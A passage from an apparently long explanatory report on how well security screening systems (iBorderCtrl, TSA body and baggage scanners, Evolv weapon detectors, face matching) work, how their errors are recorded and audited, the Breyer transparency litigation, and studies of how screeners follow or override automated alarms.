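| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 13.7% |
| 1 in 4 | 50% |

A quarter of all travellers would have to be lying for a flagged traveller to be as likely to be lying as telling the truth. Being cleared is also weak evidence of honesty. If 5 percent of travellers lie, 98.2 percent of those the system clears are honest, compared with 95 percent of all travellers.

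Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik conclude that iBorderCtrl is very unlikely to work in practice. The low share of correct flags doesn't establish this on its own, because the body scanner's share is far lower and it can still be worth using. If officers questioned 269 travellers at random, they would speak to about 13 liars, compared with 37 if they questioned the 269 that iBorderCtrl flagged. That would be a real improvement if the tool were as accurate at a border as it was in tests, which is doubtful because so few people were tested.

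The more serious difference is that a pat-down after a flag usually settles whether someone is carrying a bomb, while questioning rarely settles whether someone lied. The 100,000 harmless travellers can therefore catch their flights, but any of the 232 honest travellers may leave under a suspicion that nobody could confirm or remove.

### Misses that nobody sees

Instead of relying on small tests, an agency could count errors in daily use. This works fairly well for false alarms, because the agency can count the times a scanner raises an alarm and the officer finds nothing. But officers generally don't search people who set off no alarm, so if one of them carries a knife onto a flight, the agency never finds out.

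Field data can therefore look the same for a good machine and a bad one. If a checkpoint reports 50 alarms and two knives in a month, its scanner may have found both knives that came through, or two out of 20. As with the retuned portal monitors, a drop in alarms doesn't by itself show that a machine has improved, because it may just be less sensitive.

Officers could fill the gap by searching a random sample of the people who set off no alarm. This could work for common items such as pocket knives, but not for bombs. In the earlier example, only 1 in 38 million of the passengers who set off no alarm is carrying a bomb, so officers could search a thousand of them every day for fifty years and would probably still find no bombs.

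Agencies have two partial remedies, both of which involve creating threats that they know are present. In a covert test, someone posing as an ordinary passenger tries to take a prohibited or simulated item through a checkpoint. Because the tester knows about the item, the agency can count a miss. The test also covers the whole process, including the officer, under nearly normal conditions.

Tests in which people try to get past security screening are slow and expensive, so few are run and the results are uncertain. If testers got through in 4 of 20 attempts, the measured miss rate would be 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent. The result also depends on how difficult the testers made the task. When a tester gets through, it may be unclear whether the machine or the officer was at fault unless someone examines the recordings.

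The other remedy is to insert fictional threats into X-ray displays. Software adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the officer is supposed to report it. The software then reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the officer noticed it. This can produce many results for each officer with little effort. It also gives officers something to find, which helps because people who look for very rare things tend to miss them.

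However, inserting an image after the scan tests only the person looking at the display. It doesn't test whether the X-ray machine would have produced a clear image of a real threat, or whether automatic detection software would have flagged it. To test the software in the same way, the agency would have to add the fictional threat to the data before the software analyses it, much as researchers did with simulated radiation sources in portal monitor records. The result would then depend on how realistic the simulation was.

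### After the machine reaches the airport

Approval shows at best that a machine worked when the laboratory tested it. In 2015 and 2016, DHS tested a sample of the explosive trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners in use at airports, and some no longer met the detection requirements. TSA officials told GAO that the failed units had not been adequately maintained and that TSA had since introduced better controls.

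Officers check their machines regularly, but these checks weren't designed to show whether a machine has become worse at detecting explosives. For one type of baggage scanner, the officer runs a kit containing items of various densities through the machine and confirms that they appear correctly on the monitor. GAO pointed out that a machine can pass this check even when its ability to detect explosives has declined.

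Testers can't use real explosives at an airport. DHS can take a trace detector back to a laboratory, but it can't easily do that with a body scanner, so TSA has turned to indirect tests that measure the scanner's image quality. The idea is that a scanner whose images are as sharp as they were in the laboratory should still detect what it detected there. For this to work, someone has to establish in the laboratory how much the image can deteriorate before detection falls below the requirement. Otherwise, TSA could find that the image was 10 percent worse without knowing whether the scanner still met the requirement.

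CT baggage scanners already had a national standard for such tests, and TSA used it for the machines that screen checked luggage. GAO considered this notable progress. Body scanners were harder to test because their standard was still a draft in 2023.

In 2019, GAO recommended that TSA develop a process for checking machines after deployment, and that it then carry out that process. TSA adopted a policy in 2020 and revised it in December 2023 to call for reviews every two to three years. As of July 2026, GAO listed the first recommendation as implemented and the second as partially addressed. GAO was concerned that the reviews had not collected enough test data and that TSA had no specific plans for measuring how well body scanners and CT scanners detect threats. In February 2026, TSA said it had carried out an image-quality test plan for body scanners and developed a test plan for deployed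 CT scanners. GAO was waiting for the results. There is still no public confirmation that airport scanners detect what they did when TSA certified them, more than ten years after DHS found the faulty units.

### Evolv's weapon detectors

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners called Evolv Express to schools, hospitals and stadiums. It advertised them as more accurate than metal detectors and said they used artificial intelligence to find weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sued the company over these claims.

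The FTC alleged that Evolv's scanners had failed to detect weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner, and someone used it to stab a student. School officials responded by raising the scanner's sensitivity, which usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. The miss came to light because of the stabbing. If the knife had stayed in a bag all day, the school would have counted its carrier as one more student who entered without an alarm.

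In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting intended to detect more knives. The company acknowledged that the setting would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms, and that schools might need more staff. The FTC alleged in its complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, that the scanners detect only metallic objects and that the difference from a metal detector was "solely a marketing distinction".

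According to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*, the BBC reported in 2022 that Evolv's scanner could not consistently detect guns or bombs, after the security analysis firm IPVM made a freedom-of-information request. The BBC later reported that Evolv had falsely claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology.

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge signed the order in December 2024. The order, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows the company to make claims about matters such as detection, false alarms and the use of AI only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them. That means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. But the order doesn't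 require Evolv to publish that evidence, so a parent or a ticket holder still can't check it.

The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying them, presumably because they had been able to see how well the scanners worked. In a month's trial, a school would have learned how often laptops set off alarms, but very little about how often the scanners missed weapons unless it had also sent test weapons through.

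New York City ran a scanning trial in its subway in the summer of 2024. Two months after it ended, and after repeated requests from City & State (2024), a local politics publication, the police released a brief statement of the results. They reported 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, with 118 false positives and 12 knives recovered. CBS News reported that the scans found no guns. The Legal Aid Society, which provides lawyers to New Yorkers who cannot afford them, called the pilot objectively a failure.

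False positives were 4.29 percent of the scans. If each knife came from a separate alarm, about 1 alarm in 11 led to a knife. That is far better than the odds for the imaginary body scanner, because knives are much more common than bombs. The city's mayor, Eric Adams, had predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to identify someone carrying a gun. At the pilot's false-positive rate, scanning a million riders would produce about 43,000 false alarms.

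The police found no guns, but that is almost no evidence about whether the scanners can detect them. Even if the scanners never missed a gun and 1 in 2,000 scanned riders carried one, the police would have had about a 25 percent chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. They would also have found none if the scanners had missed every gun. Riders could refuse the search, and someone with a gun had good reason to. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the statement did not include the number of refusals, the time each screening took or the number of officers needed. The Legal Aid Society's verdict may be fair about the use of police time, but the pilot can't be used to determine whether the scanners work.

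Baltimore's figures raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that Evolv scanners in 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30 percent trigger an alert. Nearly all of these approximately 4,200 daily alerts are for things like laptops and drink containers. The schools reported no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. The system may be acting as a deterrent, as an official suggested, but the figures would look the same if hardly any students had ever brought weapons, or if the scanners were missing them.

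The false alarm rates of 4 percent in New York and 30 percent in Baltimore also show that the product has no single rate. The rate depends on the sensitivity setting and on what people carry, such as the laptops many students have with them.

Evolv has kept growing despite this. Evolv (2026) said in May that it was screening about four million people a day and that its customers had used Express to tag more than 1.7 million weapons since 2021. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from that figure without knowing how many weapons the scanners missed. By April, the company had agreed to pay investors who said it had misled them about matters including its main product and testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). The settlement still needed a court's approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint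 as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reported in August that Evolv had added 70 customers in the second quarter.

The company also sells a bag scanner, eXpedite, that needs no trained operator to interpret the X-ray images. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* reports that the scanner was designated under a federal law that can limit the liability of companies selling anti-terrorism technology. The company's announcement cites "high clear rates" in two school districts. A high clear rate means that most bags go through without an alarm, but it doesn't show how many weapons the scanner misses.

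### Public tests of face matching

Face matching shows that error rates for a security technology don't have to be secret. At some airport checkpoints, a camera photographs the traveller and software scores how similar the picture is to the one on her identity document. If the score falls below a threshold, an officer has to check her identity another way. A false alarm is a failure to match an honest traveller with her own photograph, while a miss is a false match, in which the software accepts someone using another person's document.

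The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, has tested face recognition software for years in a programme long known as the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs the developers have not seen. It then publishes both error rates for each algorithm and names the developer. A journalist or a rival company can see which algorithm makes fewer mistakes and whether a new version is better than the last.

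Misses are easy to count in these tests because NIST knows who is in each photograph. Any two pictures of different people can stand in for an impostor with a borrowed passport, so a collection of a million photographs contains nearly 500 billion possible impostor pairs. By contrast, a laboratory that tests bomb detection has to prepare every threat by hand. Publishing the results is also less risky than it is for bomb detection, because an average error rate does little to help an impostor find a passport that would work for him.

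Publishing the results also lets people find problems that a pass mark would hide. In 2019, NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka published a study of how 189 algorithms performed on different groups of people. For many algorithms, the false match rate was 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. Some had much smaller differences, so a buyer could choose one of those. At a passport check, a high false match rate mainly makes it easier for an impostor to use the document of someone from the same group. An honest traveller is more likely to suffer from a failure to match, which NIST measures separately.

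An individual alarm can be weak evidence that a traveller is an impostor, even when the software's published error rate is low. If the software failed to match 0.5 percent of honest travellers, two million checks would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 20 impostors among the travellers, only about 1 alarm in 500 would be for an impostor.

NIST's results also describe a particular version of an algorithm, tested on particular photographs. An airport may have worse lighting, an older version or a different threshold, and real impostors can choose a document whose owner looks like them. If the camera keeps failing to recognise a traveller, she would need to know the airport's version and threshold before she could use the published figures to judge how unusual her experience was.

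## What is recorded, and who can examine it

A published error rate measures how often a system is wrong, but a traveller can't use it to find out whether the system was wrong about her. Someone has to review her particular alarm, and they can use only the records the agency kept.

### Six things an auditor needs

Suppose the driver of the tile truck complains a month later that the port stopped him for no good reason. An auditor who wants to reconstruct the alarm needs six things:

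| Item | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Raw reading | Whether the sensor picked up anything unusual |
| Software version | Which program to run the reading through again |
| Settings | Whether the reading was over that machine's threshold on that day |
| Output | Whether the machine raised an alarm, and for which part of the load |
| Officer's action | Whether the officer followed the procedure or searched for some other reason |
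| Outcome | Whether the alarm was false |

The six items also have to be linked. If a body scanner raises an alarm and the officer then swabs the passenger's hands, two machines produce results a minute apart. An auditor with both machines' logs but no common reference number might not be able to tell which swab belonged to which passenger, particularly if their clocks are out of sync.

Ports have an advantage here because trucks have number plates and containers have painted numbers. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has installed radiation monitors at ports, airports and border crossings around the world, along with cameras and software that reads these numbers. *Operationally Focused Data Analytics for Optimizing Radiation Portal Monitor–Based Nuclear Smuggling Detection* (Kuhn, Peña and colleagues, 2023) describes how servers at each site's central alarm station collect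 the sensor data. The researchers had analysed this data, together with what the operators had entered, for more than 15 sites.

They wanted to improve training and efficiency, but much the same data would also help settle drivers' complaints. Looking at many alarms together can also expose problems that no single record would. If an operator clears every alarm within ten seconds as "natural radioactivity", each entry looks fine on its own, but the pattern suggests that nobody is checking.

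The Nogales kiosk is at the other extreme, since the border agency kept none of the six items.

### Getting a second reading

A stored reading is of little use if only the manufacturer's software can open it. For radiation detectors, the American standard ANSI N42.42 defines a common file format. A file can hold the counts in each energy channel, the length of the measurement, the background, and the calibration that converts channel numbers into energies. It can also hold the result of an automated analysis and the name, version and settings of the algorithm that produced it. One file can therefore hold the first four items in the table, and the port has to add what the officer did and found.

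Without the calibration, an auditor could see a peak in the counts but couldn't tell what caused it. Suppose a detector's channels are each 3 kiloelectronvolts (keV) wide and the counts peak around channel 487. That corresponds to 1,461 keV, the energy of the gamma rays from natural potassium, which would be expected in a load of tiles.

US border officers who can't explain an alarm can send the spectrum from a handheld detector to the agency's own scientists, who can consult specialists at the Department of Energy's laboratories. This is probably the closest thing in security screening to a medical second opinion. The specialist examines the peaks in the spectrum without relying on the portal monitor's rule. If she recognises potassium and perhaps thorium, she can tell the officer that the spectrum fits ceramic tiles.

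The analyst's answer explains what was in the truck, but it doesn't settle whether the portal's threshold was sensible, which is the driver's complaint. She normally answers while the truck is waiting, because the officer has to decide whether to release it. Someone can repeat her analysis a month later only if the port kept the file, and N42.42 specifies how to write a file but not how long to keep it.

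DICOS (Digital Imaging and Communications in Security) is a data format for baggage scanners, adapted from the one hospitals use for X-rays and CT scans. It can store an image together with a threat report, which records what the detection software marked and the result it gave. TSA's plan to run one company's algorithm on another company's scanner depends on a common format like this.

It would help auditors too. An agency could send the scan of the hair dryer to an experienced examiner elsewhere, or run it through a rival's detector. But if the rival's software raised no alarm, that would show only that the two programs disagree. To check the original score of 0.62, the auditor would need the original program in working order, and a manufacturer that has replaced it three times may no longer have a computer that runs it. CT scanners also calculate their images from thousands of X-ray measurements,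 and an auditor who starts with the finished image can't catch a mistake in that calculation.

### The scan that nobody keeps

Airport body scanners leave no image that could be sent to anyone. US regulations require them to use automated target recognition, so the officer sees only a generic figure. According to TSA's published privacy assessments, checkpoint machines also don't store or transmit the images the software analyses. EU rules adopted in 2011 prohibit scanners from storing or printing images that a person reviews, and require each image to be deleted as soon as the passenger is cleared.

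There were good reasons not to store images. In 2010, it emerged that a scanner at a federal courthouse in Orlando, Florida, had saved about 35,000 images of people who walked through it. The website Gizmodo obtained some of them and published a hundred. The pictures were blurry, but storing no images clearly protects people's privacy better than promising that nobody will look at them.

That protection makes it harder for the passenger whose thigh set off the scanner to find out why. After a pat-down finds nothing, the only physical evidence of what the software reacted to is the image, which no longer exists. An engineer who had it might spot a thick seam in two minutes. A Sikh traveller who gets an alarm on every trip is worse off, because he has no image from any of them to support a complaint about the pattern.

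One possible compromise is to keep only disputed scans. A passenger who objected could ask the officer to save the image before she left the checkpoint. If 1 in 10,000 of two million daily passengers did so, TSA would save 200 images a day, all with the consent of the people in them. But the machine would have to hold everybody's image for the few minutes in which they might object, so it would need a working storage function, which is what made the Orlando images possible. Because the collection would contain only disputed alarms, it could help to explain individual cases but not to estimate how common they are.

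Alternatively, TSA could record everything except the image: the time, the software version, the marked area and the result of the pat-down. That would be enough to show how often the scanners alarm on heads or groins and how often officers find anything there. A groin alarm stored with a name could still reveal that someone has a prosthesis or is transgender, but TSA could avoid most of that privacy risk by leaving out the name.

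TSA could also ask volunteers with braids, turbans, artificial limbs or baggy trousers to walk through a test machine repeatedly. With their permission, it could keep every image and run it through each new version of the software. This would be the best way to find out what triggers the scanners, and it could be done without involving any travellers, although it would not explain a particular passenger's alarm. Recording the non-image data and testing volunteers both seem easier to justify than storing travellers' images, even disputed ones.

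### What officers have noticed

Without such records, much of the evidence about unequal alarms comes from what people remember. For its 2022 report, GAO held 12 discussion groups in Los Angeles, Atlanta and Chicago with checkpoint officers randomly chosen from those on duty. In every group, officers said they had seen the scanners alarm frequently on one or more of three kinds of passenger, namely transgender people, people in religious headwear and people with coarse hair. Supervisors at all four airports said the same. Officers explained that the scanners can't adequately screen coarse hair or heavy braids, so some passengers, including Black women, set off alarms.

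Conversations with officers at four airports aren't enough to calculate an alarm rate, and GAO warns that its findings don't generalise. Officers may also remember the turbans that set off an alarm and forget those that didn't. Still, they had no obvious reason to criticise their own equipment, and all seven advocacy organisations that GAO interviewed said that some groups were likely to be picked out more often.

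Some officers objected that this was not discrimination, because the software treats everyone alike and they have to resolve whatever it flags. They may well be right about their own motives, but software that applies one rule to everyone can still alarm far more often on one group, and only data can show whether it does.

TSA headquarters told GAO that it did not have the data because of limited resources, privacy and doubts about reliability. Officials at two of the airports thought that collecting data on scanner alarms or on waiting times for disabled passengers could be feasible. For scanner alarms, TSA had only the rates that observers recorded at a sample of airports, but it did count referrals by officers trained to watch for suspicious behaviour. These officers sent 13,187 passengers for additional screening in 2016 and 506 in 2018, after TSA had ended the stand-alone programme.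 TSA also collected demographic data on a sample of these referrals to find out whether such data could reveal unlawful profiling, but it never analysed the data to assess the programme, partly because the programme was ending.

### Why a falling total doesn't settle it

The fall in pat-downs after the 2023 software update, from about 52 to 27 percent of passengers at the sampled airports, looks as though it should have helped everyone. It need not have. Suppose that 5 percent of passengers wear religious headwear and that, before the update, 90 percent of them received a pat-down. (The group figures here are invented to fit the published totals.)

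| Share receiving a pat-down | With headwear | Everyone else | All passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 50% | 52% |
| After, if the gap closed | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| After, if nothing changed for headwear | 90% | 23.7% | 27% |

In the last row, passengers with headwear go from 1.8 times as likely as others to receive a pat-down to 3.8 times as likely. The row above has the same total, but there the two groups end up equally likely to receive one. The published percentages don't show which row is closer to the truth.

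A total can also hide a shift from one part of the body to another. When TSA first tried the new software at two airports, groin pat-downs increased. Officials told GAO that they had addressed this and that later tests found no statistically significant increase. The later result is reassuring if the tests were large, but small tests can easily miss a real increase.

According to GAO, TSA's 2023 data collection used a new form that recorded how long passengers took to get through the whole checkpoint and added a field for passengers with disabilities. GAO mentions no equivalent field for headwear, hair or gender.

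Observers could fill the gap faireasily for traits they can see. If they watched 100 passengers in turbans go through the scanners and 40 received a pat-down, the true rate would probably lie between 30 and 50 percent, above the overall rate of 27 percent. A few days at a busy airport might be enough. Observers can't see that someone is transgender, though, and asking every passenger would be more intrusive than many of the pat-downs, so volunteers would be a better source. GAO noted in 2022 that TSA had not tried covert tests designed around the experience of particular groups, or surveys of its officers on the subject.

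In August 2024, TSA officials said they planned to use the new data to work out how often passengers set off alarms, what share were false and what caused them. GAO was still waiting for evidence that TSA had used any of the data to check whether screening followed the agency's own rules against discrimination.

### Secrecy for security reasons

Even if TSA kept better records, passengers would not necessarily get to see them. Much of what TSA knows about an alarm is "sensitive security information", a legal category for unclassified material whose release TSA considers harmful to transport security. Under the regulations, the category covers screening procedures, performance data from screening equipment and any image shown on a screening monitor. If TSA kept the scan of the suitcase containing the hair dryer, the owner would have no general right to see it.

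Access requires an official need to know. Equipment makers and airport staff may qualify for the parts that concern their work. Congress can ask for the information, and its auditors read sensitive material and publish reports with the sensitive parts removed. These reports are the source of what outsiders know about failed trace detectors and missing pat-down data.

A passenger who sues in a federal district court can seek access to the information, but few people would go through the process over a pat-down. She has to show that she has a substantial need for the information and can't get an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. She or her lawyer must then pass a background check, and the judge has to issue an order protecting the information. TSA can still block access by showing that it would put the country at risk.

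Some of the secrecy is plainly justified, such as keeping the portal monitors' thresholds secret. The case is much weaker for a count of pat-downs among people in turbans, and TSA evidently saw no harm in letting GAO publish the overall percentages. US law forbids TSA from using the label to conceal errors or avoid embarrassment, but someone who can't read a document will have trouble proving that TSA withheld it for one of those reasons.

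US freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold manufacturers' confidential commercial information. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, agencies no longer have to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. Manufacturers can withhold such information even from official reviewers, as the National Academies committee found when it asked for PolyScore's 22 features. The fullest public argument about commercial secrecy concerns iBorderCtrl, the EU's lie-detection project.

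### The iBorderCtrl documents

In November 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German civil-liberties campaigner, asked the European Commission for the project's papers under the EU's regulation on public access to documents. The request went to the Research Executive Agency (REA), which managed the grant. The EU General Court's *Sitzungsbericht* (2020), a summary of the dispute prepared for the hearing, lists 15 project documents. One was already public, and REA had released three with passages blacked out and withheld the other 11 entirely.

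An auditor would have wanted several of the 11 refused documents. One was a paper on profiling and stigma that analysed false alarms. Others set out the system's architecture, the legal review and the ethics adviser's assessment. Two of the progress reports compared technical results with the project's own performance indicators.

REA argued that competitors would profit from all the documents. A rival who read the progress reports could see which steps had turned out to be unnecessary and build a similar product faster and more cheaply. Patents would not prevent this, because other companies could still sell something comparable. REA also said that the ethics papers were specific to this project, so publishing them could damage the partners' reputations. It added that research partners would be less willing to hand over the sensitive material it depended on if they couldn't trust it to keep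 that material confidential.

Breyer replied that the ethical risks of a technology are not a trade secret, that universities had written some of the papers, and that the public had paid for the whole project. He argued that research counts as scientific only if other people can criticise, test and reproduce it. He added that scientists disagreed about whether visual lie detection worked, that the people doing the research had an interest in its use, and that nobody could rule out discrimination without the data. Because border agencies could not use such a system without a new law, he thought voters and legislators needed the documents before they had to decide.

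REA answered that the case concerned access to documents, not the quality of the research. Experts had assessed the project before the EU chose to fund it, and REA said it had no duty to check whether the methods were scientifically accepted. It added that the public would get summaries of the results and any peer-reviewed articles.

Breyer conceded that researchers might leave things out of their reports if they knew the public would read them, but he thought REA had no right to know more than the people who had paid. Such omissions would be a real loss for an auditor, since a frank report restricted to inspectors is more useful than a bland public one. The weakness in REA's position is that it offered outsiders no such inspector. The Commission said that independent experts had confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, but according to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, a page on his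 own website, it refused to release their evaluation.

The parties even disagreed about who had taken part in the trials. Breyer told the court that anyone could join them, including competitors. REA said that only border guards and project staff had taken part. That is hard to reconcile with the reporter's test at the Hungarian border, as is the Commission's similar statement to Parliament.

### What the courts decided

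On 15 December 2021, the General Court annulled part of REA's decision. It found that REA had overlooked Breyer's request for the papers on how the project had been authorised, according to a summary published by the Court of Justice of the European Union. REA had also withheld passages on general questions that would arise whatever the system's design. The agency could not keep a document secret just because it was marked "confidential", and still had to examine its contents.

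But the court allowed REA to withhold the assessments of this particular project's legal and ethical implications, along with its technical solutions. It accepted that these were commercially sensitive and held that Breyer had not shown an overriding public interest in releasing them.

According to AI Regulation, a legal commentary site, the court found that REA had been wrong to refuse full access to the paper on the ethics adviser's appointment, partial access to five others and fuller versions of the three it had redacted. Five of the original 11 documents stayed closed, the quality-management plan and all four progress and annual reports. Patrick Breyer says he then received many documents with considerable redactions. A reader could learn from them what might go wrong with lie detection in general, but not what this project had concluded about its own false alarms.

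It is hard to judge a redaction without seeing the hidden text. In one case outsiders could see it, because Breyer obtained the full text of a redacted document and published it before the court had ruled. REA had told the court that the hidden passages in the project's communication plans described the partners' relations with selected businesses and academics. By Breyer's account, they also set out plans to approach members of the European Parliament and others to encourage legal reforms, since using the technology at borders would require a new law. Such plans are not technical secrets, though they may be normal for a research project that hopes to have an effect. The court held the early publication against Breyer when it divided the costs.

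In *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, its response to the judgment, the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the court's acceptance that the public has an interest in overseeing how surveillance technology is developed. Breyer appealed because that interest had not been enough to open the files. He no longer disputed that the remaining material was commercially sensitive, but argued that the public interest outweighed this, given the public funding, the scientific doubts and the risk to fundamental rights.

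The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023 but found two errors in the General Court's reasoning, according to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary. The General Court had said that the public's interest was partly protected because EU institutions and member states could ask for the project's results. But they must keep whatever they receive confidential, so their access does nothing for the public. The General Court had also relied on the partners' legal duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice pointed out that this duty doesn't prove the partners have complied with it, and can't justify refusing documents that would let people check.

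Neither error changed the outcome, because the Court of Justice treated both passages as remarks on which the judgment did not depend. De Bandt nevertheless sees the ruling as a first step towards recognising a public interest strong enough to override commercial secrecy. Techdirt's *EU-Funded ‘Automated Deception Detection’ Border Security Project Concludes, But Public Aren’t Allowed*, a comment piece, calls the ruling "retrogressive". Both views are defensible, but the second correction is useful to anyone who wants to audit such a system, because agencies often answer questions about discrimination by pointing to their rules against it.

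The ruling left the public relying on published results. As AI Regulation quotes it, the Court of Justice reasoned that the public interest really concerned possible future use of the technology, and that publishing the results would satisfy it. Yet Minkin and Brandner noted a year later that the field test results had still not appeared. Even the project's complete file may have lacked the figures an auditor needs most. Patrick Breyer says that, in reply to his parliamentary questions, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project never evaluated what share of people the system classed as potential liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups.

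## How officers use and override the system's advice

When nobody has measured how often a system is wrong, a traveller's main protection is the officer who receives the alarm. That protection depends partly on what the agency allows the officer to do.

### Who may clear an alarm

Some agencies require a search after every alarm. This rule applies to US body scanners, apart from the rescan exception, and to much baggage screening, in which software marks areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. A flagged bag goes straight to a second officer, who swabs or opens it. Neither officer can skip the search because the alarm looks wrong. But the officer who does the search obtains evidence that the software did not have, and decides what it means.

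Other agencies let the officer at the screen clear the alarm. If she looks at the marked area and recognises something harmless, the passenger collects the bag without a search. She makes her own judgement, but she bases it on the same X-ray image that the software analysed. Countries differ on which of these rules they apply to cabin bags, according to *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) from CASRA, a Zurich research centre that also supplies X-ray training to border agencies.

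In a border interview, an officer may consider a kiosk's red rating of an answer alongside his own impression of the traveller, the passport and the travel history, with no rule for combining them. This arrangement gives the officer the most freedom, but it is also the hardest to review because even he may not know how much the red rating influenced him.

### Experiments with airport screeners

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners from two international airports without software, with alarms they could clear, and with alarms that always led to a search. Searching after every alarm gave the best detection by screener and software together, but slightly more false alarms. The software substantially helped screeners with less than a year's experience. Experienced screeners already spotted complete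 bombs well, so the software helped them only with material that is harder to recognise.

Why would a screener who is free to clear alarms do worse than the software's own verdict? Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners on a simulated task with three versions of the software. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), which Hügli wrote, gives these figures:

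| Simulated software | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Less sensitive | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Sensitive, but active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

The last two columns nearly match, so the share of alarms screeners acted on was roughly the share that were correct. They acted on correct alarms more often than on false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. But with the sensitive version, they ignored about half the correct alarms on difficult targets. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms start to ignore true ones.

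The same habit spared many innocent passengers a search. When the software flagged 20 percent of harmless bags, the screeners cleared most of the flagged ones and sent about as many harmless bags to a search as they did with the versions that flagged 5 percent.

At a working checkpoint, alarms are right far less often than they were in this experiment. Even counting fictional threats and covert tests, only 1 or 2 images in 100 contain an explosive. At 1 in 100, the share of the sensitive version's alarms that were right would be

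0.86 × 0.01 ÷ (0.86 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) ≈ 4%

For the less sensitive version, about 11 percent of alarms would be correct. If screeners kept clearing more alarms as the share of correct ones fell, they would clear nearly every alarm at this level, but nobody has shown that they do. Hügli's group recommends that airports tell screeners to send every flagged bag for a search when fewer than half the alarms are correct. At realistic base rates, that advice applies to all three versions. CASRA considers searching every flagged bag workable if the software flags about 5 percent of bags, but not if it flags 20 percent.

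### Ignored alarms and trusted silence

An officer may disregard a correct alarm because the software has raised false ones before. She may also rely on the software when it has missed something. If a bag without an alarm nearly always turns out to be harmless, examining it closely starts to feel like a waste of time.

Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Merks and Schwaninger (2022) found both failures in one experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. Each of the 100 screeners judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb, with up to 15 seconds per image. One group worked without software. The other two groups had simulated software that flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, and one of these groups had harder images than the other. The researchers told the screeners in advance how often the software was right.

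Screeners ignored 42 percent of the correct alarms on the easier images and 54 percent on the harder ones. Of the bombs that the software had missed, they missed 60 percent and 82 percent. Applied to the number of bombs and alarms, the published percentages give these averages for each screener:

| | Flagged bombs sent for search (of 12) | Unflagged bombs spotted (of 4) | False alarms sent for search (of 34) |
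|---|---|---|---|
| Screener may clear alarms, easier images | 7.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Screener may clear alarms, harder images | 5.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Search after every alarm | 12 | as above, if the screener still looks | 34 |

When screeners could clear alarms, about 30 harmless items avoided a search. For their owners, that would be the quickest way to have the mistake corrected. But the screeners also cleared the alarms on 5 to 6.5 of the 12 bombs that the software had found.

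Both failures were worse on the harder images, which suggests how they are connected. A screener who can see what is in a bag can tell a true alarm from a false one and notice a threat the software missed. If she can't make out the contents, she can only judge the software's output by her expectation that alarms are usually false and that bags without alarms are usually fine.

The 82 percent figure probably exaggerates over-reliance, however. Some of the bombs the software missed were surely hard to see, and screeners would have missed some of them without any software. Separating the two causes would require knowing how often the unaided group missed those same bombs.

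Agencies can't detect either failure just by asking officers how much they trust the equipment. Huegli and colleagues surveyed 59 of the screeners about their trust in the software and found no significant relationship between their answers and how often they followed its advice.

Officers can't catch a prohibited item that the software misses if they never see the image. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, reported in April that a scanner manufacturer had obtained European certification for software that flags prohibited items, including for use in "alarm-only" screening, where officers look only at images with an alarm. They can still clear a false alarm, but any item the software misses goes on to the aircraft. Whether that is a reasonable trade-off depends on how many misses officers would otherwise have caught. In the 2022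 experiment they caught fewer than half, but in a later one, with different images, they caught most.

### An alarm in the wrong place

That later experiment tested alarms that point at the wrong thing. A bag may contain a knife while the software, which looks only for explosives, marks a harmless object next to it. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The software flagged 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms. For one group, all the false alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. For the third, they were split evenly between the two kinds of bag.

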